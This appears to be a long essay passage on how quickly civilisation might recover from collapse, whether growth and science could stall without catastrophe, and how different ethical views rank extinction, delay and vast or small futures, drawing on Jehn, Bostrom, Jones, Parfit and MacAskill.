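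Cities have recovered from great destruction at very different speeds. In Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people, some trains and water pumps were running again within days and the population recovered within a decade. Rome did not pass its ancient peak of about a million inhabitants until the 1930s. But both disasters were local, as past collapses have generally been.

In *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn 2024), Florian Jehn roughly estimates the time people would need to rebuild from nothing. He divides the path from foraging to modern industry into three stages and adds up how long each has typically taken.

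| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to settled farming | 2,000 years | Archaeology of the Near East and radiocarbon records of past populations |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | The histories of 23 regions in Seshat, a historical database |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | The falling share of people who work in farming |

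The total is about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500), or 0.3% to 0.9% of a million years. Survivors who kept farming and some form of government might need only the last 500 years, and could be quicker still with help from old books and machines. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by adopting technology that other countries already had. Jehn doubts that survivors could match this, because they would have no industrial country to learn from.

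The radiocarbon evidence for the first stage is indirect, because archaeologists used the amount of dated material as a proxy for population. They found that most declines over the past 30,000 years took between 100 and 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. These figures may be a poor guide to recovery from a collapse in which survivors had to reinvent farming, which a population recovering from a famine doesn't have to do. The archaeologists also found that societies with more frequent declines recovered faster. Jehn takes this as a warning, because modern civilisation has had little practice at recovering.

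His estimates also assume favourable conditions and come largely from places where people completed the transition, so they are better evidence of how long the transition takes than of how likely it is.

### Could survivors fail to rebuild?

Some stages of recovery are more likely to succeed than others. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, and Jehn notes that complex pre-industrial societies arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas. He thinks recovery to a pre-industrial level is likely within a few thousand years if the collapse leaves the environment in reasonable condition.

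He is less sure that foragers would take up farming again, because modern humans lived without it for most of their 200,000 years. That history is weak evidence about survivors, though, because most would know that farming is possible and many would have domesticated crops. Farming would be harder to recover if those crops died out while people were foraging. Baum and colleagues consider survivors much more likely never to lose farming than never to recover it.

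The recovery of industry is much more doubtful. Industry developed only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Baum and colleagues point out that the Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans had advanced learning and large trading networks but did not industrialise. Historians have suggested that Britain needed expensive labour, cheap energy, available capital and a scientific culture to industrialise. If it needed all of them together, survivors might wait a long time for the same combination.

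A single origin doesn't show that industry is improbable, though, because British methods may have spread before other societies had time to develop their own. Jehn adds that inventions sometimes arrive late only because nobody has thought of them. For example, Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did. Survivors would already have many of the ideas, even if they lacked the means to use them.

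The usual reason for pessimism about recovery is a shortage of fuel. A Happier World warns in its summary that 80 million people would have an "incredibly hard time" industrialising without easily accessible coal. Baum and colleagues suggest that hydropower could partly replace coal, since rivers could supply a lot of energy and are fairly easy to use. They also warn that not all the metal in ruined cities would be usable. Even medieval European forges could not get hot enough to melt iron, so survivors might have plenty of steel but few ways to recast it.

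A warmer climate could make farming harder and shrink the surplus that industry needs. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* discusses parts of the climate system in which change becomes self-perpetuating beyond a certain temperature. Of 16 such tipping elements, six are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, including the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets. Changes such as the loss of these ice sheets would not necessarily stop if industrial emissions ended.

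Baum and colleagues tentatively judge that survivors who still had farming would be about as likely as not to recover industry. They present this as a hand-drawn sketch to show how unsure they are. But Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding can remain possible and still never happen. Suppose that in every thousand years the survivors have a chance *r* of recovering industry and a chance *h* of dying out. The probability that they ever recover it is

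r / (r + h).

If *r* is 10% and *h* is 1%, the probability of rebuilding is 91% and the wait averages about 9,000 years. If *r* is only 0.1%, the probability is 9%, so survivors would probably die out before rebuilding, even though they could rebuild at any time.

The human past gives some idea of *h*. If foragers had faced a 1% risk of extinction every thousand years, they would have had only about a 13% chance of lasting 200,000 years, compared with 82% at a risk of 0.1%. A population spread over several continents therefore probably faces a risk below 1% from natural hazards, although we could only have observed a past in which our ancestors survived. A few hundred people on one remote island would face a much higher risk, and Baum and colleagues doubt that such a population could last for many thousands of years. Bostrom's optimism is more reasonable for a collapse that leaves millions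 of people on several continents.

The chance of rebuilding might also vary with the climate. Baum and colleagues suggest, from very sparse data, that perhaps one in three warm periods is suitable for developing farming. If warm periods occur roughly every 100,000 years, and survivors lost farming and did not redevelop it in the present one, their descendants would wait about 300,000 years on average for another suitable period. That delay would take up 30% of a future lasting a million years, but only 0.03% of one lasting a billion.

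### How much depends on the chance of recovery

The length of the delay and the chance of recovery can be put into one calculation. Let *q* be the probability that survivors never rebuild, *d* the length of the setback if they do, and *T* the length of time under consideration. If we count only the years in which an advanced civilisation exists, the expected share of the future lost is

q + (1 − q) × d/T.

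The table uses a setback of 1,000 years.

| Horizon | Recovery certain | 1% chance of no recovery | 50% chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 11% | 55% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 1 billion years | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |

Over a million years, a 1% chance of no recovery adds ten times as much to the expected loss as the thousand-year delay does. To treat the collapse as only a delay, someone would have to be over 99.9% sure of recovery, and none of the evidence above supports that much confidence.

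The table is also based on a single collapse. If civilisation collapsed repeatedly, with an average of 10,000 years between each recovery and the next collapse, and each recovery took 5,000 years, it would spend a third of the time below its earlier level. A longer time horizon would not reduce that share.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2014

In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), the three argued about how much weight to give the possibility of recovery. Karnofsky was then at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

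Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human power over the environment that stayed flat for most of history and then shot upwards. A global catastrophe could send it back towards the bottom. He said this should be about as frightening as extinction, because the rise has been so short that we can't be confident people would resume it. He therefore saw little use in sharply distinguishing global catastrophic risks from existential risks. He also thought it too speculative to say which disasters could kill everyone, since any huge disruption might lead to a world war.

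Yudkowsky replied that if one disaster has a 90% chance of permanently preventing humanity's expansion into space and another has a 1% chance, the first is 90 times as bad for the long-term future. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought that the events people call existential risks would mostly cause catastrophes short of extinction. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large slice for global catastrophe and a tiny one for extinction, and Yudkowsky did not dispute them.

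Both points fit the calculation above. Suppose a biological attack is 50 times as likely to cause a collapse as to kill everyone, and a collapse has a 2% chance of being permanent. Collapse and immediate extinction then contribute equally to the expected loss, even though extinction is 50 times as bad for the long-term future as the average collapse.

Yudkowsky also said that existential risk already includes a collapse from which people never recover, so part of the dispute was about words. They disagreed more substantially about how fragile progress is. Karnofsky suspected that modern growth depends on a rare combination of cooperation, scientific culture and respect for innovation, and that people might lose some of these without understanding what they had lost. Yudkowsky saw growth as more ordinary, because investment yields a surplus that people can reinvest, as when a farmer plants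 two seeds and gets three back. He noted that farming had multiplied the population at least a hundredfold before industry existed. Karnofsky answered that more people had not meant higher living standards or a better chance of reaching the stars. Yudkowsky was also very sceptical that a lack of easily extracted oil would prevent recovery.

Muehlhauser suggested that they might disagree about whether 10,000 survivors would have another industrial revolution, but they did not pursue the point. Yudkowsky said he "sort of semi-agree[d]" that the distinction between disasters that could kill everyone and those that couldn't was not the most important one. He expected humanity's fate to depend on something unlike present trends, such as self-improving AI, whereas Karnofsky put more weight on keeping general progress going. Karnofsky said their main disagreement was about how much anyone can know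 about the future.

Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a disaster just because some people would survive it. But over a million years, a civilisation that recovered would have a very different future from one that never did, even if we may be unable to tell in advance which a given disaster would lead to.

### Permanent effects of a temporary collapse

Even if recovery were certain, people might regain the old level of technology but build a different civilisation. A lasting change in the course of history is often called a trajectory change, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Baum and colleagues report that Beckstead favours any action that improves the long-term trajectory, and tentatively suggests that preventing catastrophes with long-term effects may be the most effective way to do so.

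Haydn Belfield makes a similar point in a comment on A Happier World's summary, where he outlines his chapter for the collection *How Worlds Collapse*. He considers both extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

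A disaster would not spare people at random, which is one reason to expect different systems. According to Baum and colleagues, the survivors of an extreme pandemic might live mainly on remote islands or in communities with no outside contact. In other disasters, soldiers and officials in bunkers or people who had stockpiled supplies might do well. A world descended from people in military bunkers could have quite different politics from one descended from subsistence farmers. Baum and colleagues think scientific habits of thought would be less likely to last if most survivors came from farming or foraging communities that had never depended on industry.

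Some pressures would push the new societies back towards familiar forms. Grain is easy to store and transport, so rulers can tax it, which helps states to form. Modern grains are available in every major region of the world, and survivors who grew them might end up with rulers and taxes again whatever they first believed. Complex states also arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas, which suggests that some institutions don't depend on a particular starting point.

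Differences in values could also fade. If a tenth of the remaining difference disappeared every century, about 35% would be left after 1,000 years and 0.5% after 5,000. A slow recovery would then give the survivors' values more time to disappear before anyone regained advanced technology.

Biological effects can last longer. A crop or wild species that died out during the collapse would stay extinct unless people had saved its seeds or learned to recreate it. A small founding population would also leave genetic traces in its descendants. Rodriguez cites research finding that today's roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew rapidly, but they still have higher rates of several hereditary diseases.

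Values would have a permanent effect only if they lasted until something fixed them in place. A recovered civilisation might fix its values by setting up a world government that never fell, or by settling other planets under rules that later generations couldn't change. A civilisation that had never collapsed could do the same. The collapse would matter permanently if it changed who held power, or what they believed, at the time values were fixed.

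## Could science stop without a catastrophe and leave life much as it is?

Every halt of science considered so far began with a disaster. Premise 3 would be false if science stopped without one before transforming human life. If living conditions also stayed near today's level, the conclusion would be false too.

Bostrom finds it implausible that the human condition will level off at about its present state, because it would have to do so during a period of exceptionally fast change. He also calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the rate of the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100 than when he wrote.

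That figure now looks too high. In *The future of growth*, Magnus Vinding puts recent world growth at around 3% a year, about half its rate in the mid-1960s. At 3%, the world would be about 16 times richer in 2100 than in 2007. Growth would therefore have to slow much further, and soon, for life to stay much as it is. This could happen if ideas become too hard to find, if the population shrinks, or if societies choose to stop.

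### Harder ideas

The main evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. For the United States, they measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and similar work by the average earnings of highly educated men.

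On this measure, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Each researcher now produces about 1/41 as much growth as in the 1930s. Research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in most of the cases they studied, including crop yields and treatments for cancer and heart disease. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

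Research effort can't keep doubling for long. If about one person in a thousand is a researcher and the population stays constant, ten more doublings would make everyone a researcher within 130 years.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their results therefore imply that a constant number of researchers could go on making discoveries, but growth would keep slowing. How quickly it slows depends on β, which measures how sharply research productivity falls as knowledge accumulates. In Jones's growth equation, β is 1 − φ, and λ is set to 1 here. Suppose that the number of researchers stays constant, that income per person rises in proportion to knowledge, and that growth starts at 1% a year. The table shows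 how long income would take to double and to rise 33-fold, which is how much it had risen by 2000 from its highest pre-industrial level.

| β | Time for income to double | Time for a 33-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 years | 350 years |
| 1 | 100 years | 3,200 years |
| 2 | 150 years | 54,400 years |
| 3 | 233 years | 1.2 million years |

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the whole US economy. If β is 3 worldwide, a research workforce of constant size would need more than a million years to repeat the income gain of industrialisation. After 10,000 years, people would be about 6.7 times richer than now. That would be a large gain for most of the world, but many people in rich countries already have several times the world average income and might find such a world fairly familiar. This scenario is a serious case against premise 3, because science would fade without a disaster.

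### Are ideas or markets to blame?

Some economists doubt that a shortage of ideas explains the slowdown. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. They found that firms now produce more patents per unit of research spending, but that average growth has declined after accounting for patents.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* sets out the case in more detail. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending appears to have risen by about 50% since 1977, but the data vary too much to be sure that it rose. Firms also produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Yet the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. The proposed explanation is that better firms no longer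 take business from worse ones as easily. Possible reasons include market power, regulation and poor access to finance, but nobody has established which is responsible.

If markets are the main cause of the slowdown, it is a poor guide to the next 10,000 years, because governments could reform markets. But the patent evidence doesn't show that markets are the main cause. Firms could produce as many inventions as ever while each one raised productivity by a smaller percentage, in which case both groups of economists would be right.

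People may also improve at research. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short forum post, argues that growth depends on whether better or larger research efforts outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Growth has accelerated over the long run, which suggests that they usually have. But the number of researchers was rising for much of that time, and it can't rise forever on one planet.

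### Physical limits and complexity

Vinding gives physical reasons why growth must eventually slow to almost nothing. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, it would reach its theoretical limit in about 250 years. At that limit, computers would be about forty orders of magnitude more powerful than the ones Lloyd started from. This limit could therefore end growth only long after computing had passed today's level.

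Other limits may be closer. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points out that many existing technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient. An engine that turns half its fuel's energy into useful work can at most double its efficiency. This limits how much engines can improve, but people could still invent other technologies.

Bostrom argues that the laws of physics can't explain a plateau near the present level, because they appear to permit the posthuman condition and the technologies needed to reach it. He also argues that the need for many steps wouldn't explain one if each step were feasible. Difficulty could block the path only if every route required a hugely complex system that tolerated no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts.

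Some technologies may be hard to improve beyond a certain point. Bostrom cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that safety measures can make complex systems less safe by giving them more ways to fail. Extra guards at a site, for example, increase the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them. But Bostrom considers a plateau unlikely because it would require similar barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other field that could transform human life.

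He also considers whether society might become too complex to develop further. He replies that the necessary technologies may not require a much more complex society than today's. That seems plausible, but the argument is weak because nobody knows what kind of society they would require.

### A shrinking population

Bostrom's argument about feasible steps assumes that research continues for as long as it is needed. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines how it might stop. According to 2019 UN figures, women in rich countries have an average of 1.7 children, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. If the whole world followed, each generation would have fewer people to come up with new ideas.

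In Jones's simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks by a fraction η each year, so does the growth rate. If income per person starts out growing at rate g, its future growth adds up to g/η, and income levels off at exp(g/η) times its present level. With g and η both at 1%, people end up 2.7 times as rich as they are now.

Jones estimates that income would level off at only 1.6 to 1.9 times its present level if ideas also get harder to find. The table extends his calculation to slower declines, with growth starting at 1% and a β of 3 when ideas get harder to find.

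| Yearly fall in population | Final income if ideas get no harder | Final income if ideas get harder | Time to fall from 8 billion to 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 times today's | 1.6 times today's | 690 years |
| 0.5% | 7.4 times | 1.9 times | 1,400 years |
| 0.1% | 22,000 times | 3.1 times | 6,900 years |

This weakens Bostrom's reply, because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the world has eight million researchers and their number falls by 1% a year, they and their successors will do about 800 million researcher-years of work in total, as much as eight million researchers would do in a century. Any step that required more work than that would never be completed, even if it were feasible.

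Whether a world with so few people still counts as the status quo depends on the measure. In Jones's model, average income would be modestly higher than it is today, but at a decline of 1% a year, the population would fall by 99% in about 460 years. That is larger than the 95% fall in Bostrom's pandemic scenario, though nobody would have to die early. By total population or output, it would be one of the largest changes anyone has proposed.

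Average living standards might also fall. A few million people would struggle to staff every specialised industry. Jones says that if people also lost knowledge at a constant rate, living standards would fall along with the population. He mentions Tasmania, where a small population lost technology over thousands of years. The economist who raised that example, however, thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the whole world.

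The decline couldn't go on forever. At 1% a year, the population would reach 80,000 after about 1,150 years and 8,000 after about 1,400. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between those two population sizes. If people died out, the future would change enormously without any sudden disaster, so premise 3 would be false but the conclusion would still be true. If the population stabilised instead, research could continue. In Jones's model, even a small constant population keeps producing ideas, and living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly.

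There are good reasons to expect the decline to stop. Jones mentions groups with high fertility, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group growing by 1% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, that group would be the majority in about 350 years. This assumes that the group's descendants would keep having large families, which they might not.

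Governments could also encourage people to have more children, but Jones finds that they might act too late. In his main calibration, once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy eventually lets the population decline. By then, knowledge per person is so high that additional people's ideas add little. Jones does not present any of this as a forecast. His results show that growth could end peacefully, but a lasting plateau with a population like today's would need another explanation.

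### Choosing to stop

People might also give up research while they still had the means to continue it. They need not do so deliberately, since Bostrom allows that institutions or attitudes could block development as an unintended consequence. He raises four difficulties for this idea:

- Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, although innovation now seems hard to stop.
- Every country would have to stop, and no underground group could carry on.
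- The policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years or more.
- Whatever made people stop could not itself bring about a posthuman condition, as mind control or worldwide surveillance might.

Permanence would be especially hard to achieve. If a worldwide ban had a 1% chance of failing each century, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of failure would have to be below 0.007% per century.

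Ming China's withdrawal from ocean voyages is a common example of a society abandoning a technology. RWallace's forum essay *Why safety is not safe* (2009) recounts how Admiral Zheng He's fleets reached East Africa in ships that were arguably better than any in Europe. By the sixteenth century the fleets were gone. RWallace attributes this to politics, says there is no consensus about the deeper causes, and concludes that the withdrawal ended China's "arc of progress".

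The example supports only the narrower conclusion that a government can abandon an advanced capability without a disaster forcing it to. Giving up a fleet is not the same as giving up technology, and RWallace cites no historian who connects the two. Europeans also continued to build ships and explore, so the withdrawal wasn't worldwide. RWallace suggests that political division saved Europe, and worries that globalisation may leave no outside society to continue when one civilisation stagnates. That worry is a reason to take a worldwide halt more seriously than the historical record alone would justify.

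Bostrom accepts that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance and control might maintain a plateau if it chose to preserve the status quo. He thinks a plateau might last longer than recurrent collapse because such stability is incompatible with repeated collapses.

This concession seems to conflict with his fourth difficulty, but whether it does depends on how much control the regime would need. Cameras, informers and a licence for every laboratory would meet none of the specific conditions on his posthuman list. A government could use them and leave population, income and lifespans much as they are. The plateau would then be a counterexample to premise 3, at least on material measures. But for thousands of years the regime would have to train engineers who could repair its equipment and prevent them from improving it.

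### Is there a middle path with AI?

The same disagreement arises over artificial intelligence. Some writers argue that only two kinds of future are plausible. In one, AI progress slows because it reaches a natural barrier or people decide to stop it. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange. They reason that a general intelligence would replace human judgement as well as labour, so present laws and politics would not survive unchanged. Others see AI as a powerful but normal technology, like the steam engine or the internet, and expect existing institutions to continue.

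The first view allows for a plateau, because AI progress might slow and never recover. It rules out only a future in which transformative AI arrives and society otherwise carries on as before. The second view still allows for life to change a great deal. The steam engine helped bring about the Industrial Revolution, so a technology of similar importance could be transformative even if it spread gradually.

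AI could also prevent the plateau in Jones's model by doing some of the research that a smaller population would leave undone. He mentions that automation and AI might improve our ability to produce ideas enough to keep living standards rising as the population falls.

### Does slow change add up?

If income grew at a steady 0.1% a year, it would take about 3,500 years to rise 33-fold. Each 30-year generation would be only about 3% richer than the last, so most people would not notice that they were living through a transformation as large as industrialisation.

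But if ideas keep getting harder to find, even this slow growth requires more and more researchers. With β at 3, research effort would have to grow by 0.3% a year. If the population stayed constant and the share of people doing research rose from one in a thousand to one in ten, income could keep growing at this slow rate for about 1,500 years. It would rise 4.6-fold in that time, and then its growth would slow further. Slow change could therefore stay well short of a transformation for many thousands of years.

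These calculations treat the economy as a whole, but a breakthrough in one field might be enough to change life greatly. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2 for computer chips. At that value, a constant number of researchers who at first improved a technology by 1% a year would make it 33 times better in about 500 years. If research on ageing were similar, people might live for centuries in an economy that had almost stopped growing. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in medicine, but their measures of medical progress don't provide a value of β, so it is unclear how close medicine is to a plateau.

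## Do changes of equal size matter equally?

A rise in world population from eight billion to a trillion has a proportional distance of 4.8, whether the new people flourish or suffer. A war that left 64 million survivors would be a change of the same size in the other direction. Ranking the two changes by importance requires a view on how good the resulting lives are, how long the effects last and whose welfare counts.

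### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) ends *Reasons and Persons* by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thinks the second difference is "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the deaths of the last 1% might prevent nearly all of civilised history.

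Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of future happiness. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, a war that killed 99% of people would mean about a millionth as many lives lost as extinction, provided the survivors recovered within 1,000 years. The war would cause almost as many immediate deaths as extinction, but counting all the lives people could live, its outcome would be far closer to peace.

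This reasoning depends on survivors recovering, which Parfit doesn't discuss in the passage. In the blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that survivors of such a war could rebuild civilisation and probably would. If they never did, and their descendants' lives counted for nothing, the two wars would be equally bad, so the gap between them is the larger one only if the chance of recovery is above about 50%. A lower chance would be enough for a utilitarian, because the lives of farmers who never rebuilt industry would still count. Someone who mainly values science and art might think a permanent return to subsistence farming was nearly as bad as extinction.

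### The cost of delay

Parfit's billion years assume that people stay on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives are lost if people settle space later than they could have. He makes three assumptions about the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

- it contains about 10¹³ stars;
- planet-sized computers could get 10⁴² operations per second from each star;
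- running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Together, these imply that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that computers could run minds. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

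Both estimates assume that settlement on this scale is possible and that the lives would be worth living. Counting lost lives as lost value also requires assuming that value adds up across people and that later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Bostrom argues that the conclusion still holds with some discounting of the future, and that it doesn't require a hedonistic view of welfare. Feasibility is a bigger uncertainty, since even the lower estimate assumes people living around every star in the supercluster.

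Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these figures might seem to make faster technological progress the most important goal. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By the same arithmetic, bringing settlement forward by a century is worth only as much as cutting the risk by 0.00001 percentage points. On this view, whether a transformation ever happens matters far more than whether it happens a century sooner.

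According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for the loss that would result if expansion never happened or went badly. Bostrom's figures are for the loss from delay, and the loss from extinction would be far greater.

### Growth against extinction

Technology might make people much richer and also risk killing them all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs these possibilities in a single welfare function. In his simplest model, people use advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at rate *g*, and in each year there is a risk δ of extinction. Expected welfare is

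e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance that people survive, N is the population, ρ is the discount rate and c₀ is consumption per person today. The function u gives each person's welfare:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 2, Jones's welfare measure is the earlier −1/income measure plus a constant, ū. He sets the welfare of a dead person at zero and chooses ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. He then calculates how long people should use the technology if it brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% risk of extinction each year.

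| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

For any of these values of γ, people should not use the technology at all if the yearly risk is 2%. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", so the table illustrates a trade-off and doesn't estimate a real danger.

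The effect of γ is easier to see if we set today's consumption, c, to 1. When γ is 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited consumption would add only a sixth of the welfare lost through death. When γ is 1, welfare is 6 + ln c, and consumption 403 times today's would add as much welfare as is lost through death.

In Jones's second model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt the technology. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

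| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, a jump in welfare from 6 to 7 would by itself justify a risk of one in seven. The accepted risk is half that because people would become richer even without the technology. Longer lives justify much more risk than extra consumption because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away.

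Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve. Fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate make the population permanently larger, and the model counts the extra people. In a variant with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

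The welfare function works less well for large losses. At γ = 2, welfare reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less, and few would say their lives are no better than being dead. For a permanent return to pre-industrial incomes, about a thirty-third of today's level, the function would give welfare of −26, which is far worse than extinction. This is a reason not to use the function to compare a collapse with a transformation.

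The model also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying in either case. Parfit's argument implies that extinction is much worse, since only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Jones acknowledges that many people distinguish the two, and that doing so could reduce how much risk is worth taking.

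### Four ethical views

Bostrom's main argument and Jones's model both add up welfare across people. Other ethical views can rank the same futures differently. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average quality of life of 20, and consider three possible futures:

- **Extinction:** all eight billion people now alive die suddenly, losing 40 years each.
- **Small future:** 100 billion more people live, each with a quality of life of 80.
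- **Vast future:** ten trillion more people live. For 99% of them, quality of life is 5, and for the other 1% it is −50.

In the small and vast futures, the new people live after everyone alive today has died of old age.

| View | What it counts | Extinction | Small future | Vast future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Welfare in future lives | 0 | 8 trillion | 44.5 trillion |
| Average | Welfare per life, past and future | about 20 | 50 | 4.6 |
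| Person-affecting | Years lost by people now alive | 320 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | Suffering in future lives | 0 | 0 | 5 trillion |

The total view ranks the vast future first because its size outweighs its poor quality of life. Parfit calls the general form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. He finds this very hard to accept. Anyone who agrees with him can't assume that a transformation that raises the population to a trillion is an improvement just because the change is large.

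On the average view, the vast future is the worst of the three. Extinction is bad on this view if future lives would have been better than the average life so far, or if it shortens lives that were going well. Parfit points out that the average has to include everyone who ever lives. If it included only the people alive after some action, killing everyone except the happiest would count as an improvement.

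On person-affecting views, the part of morality concerned with welfare depends on what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. Parfit discusses the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, in which it matters that we make people happy but not that we create more happy people. On this version, the gap between peace and a war that kills 99% of people can be larger than the gap between that war and one that kills everyone, which reverses Parfit's ranking. If each death takes away 40 years of life, the 99% war loses about 317 billion years and killing everyone else loses only 3 billion more, so the first gap is 99 times the second. Parfit thinks that causing someone to exist can benefit that person, and a person-affecting view that accepts this can still give great weight to future generations. Baum and colleagues add that extinction may matter to people now alive because they care about what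 happens after them.

Speed also matters more on Narveson's kind of view. Bostrom observes that people now alive can benefit from settling space only if they live long enough, so someone who holds this view has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction. Suppose a technology would let someone live another 460 years instead of 40. The gain of 420 years is about ten times the 40 years that sudden extinction would take from that person. If the technology arrived a century later, that person would gain nothing, though the delay would be trivial on Bostrom's total view.

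Suffering-focused views give more weight to suffering than to happiness. Baum and colleagues note that such views could count humanity's survival and growth as bad if these greatly increased suffering. MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness. A future would then be good overall only if suffering made up less than a fifth of its total happiness and suffering at a weight of four, or less than one-eleventh at a weight of ten.

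Parfit also describes what he calls the Asymmetry, the widespread belief that it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be worse than nothing, but that nobody has a moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. If we judged futures only by these reasons, any future with even one wretched life would be worse than an empty one. Few people accept that, and those who do needn't think it permits killing anyone.

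### Futures that survive and fall short

The small and vast futures both avoid extinction, but on most of these views they differ greatly in value. MacAskill claims in *Better Futures* that such differences may matter more than survival. To support this, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if it does, the future will on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says both figures are close to his own views.

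Removing the remaining risk would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. Since surviving futures are worth 10% of the best feasible future on average, this would gain 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add the other 90%, but only in the 80% of cases where civilisation survives, so the gain would be 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much as removing the risk.

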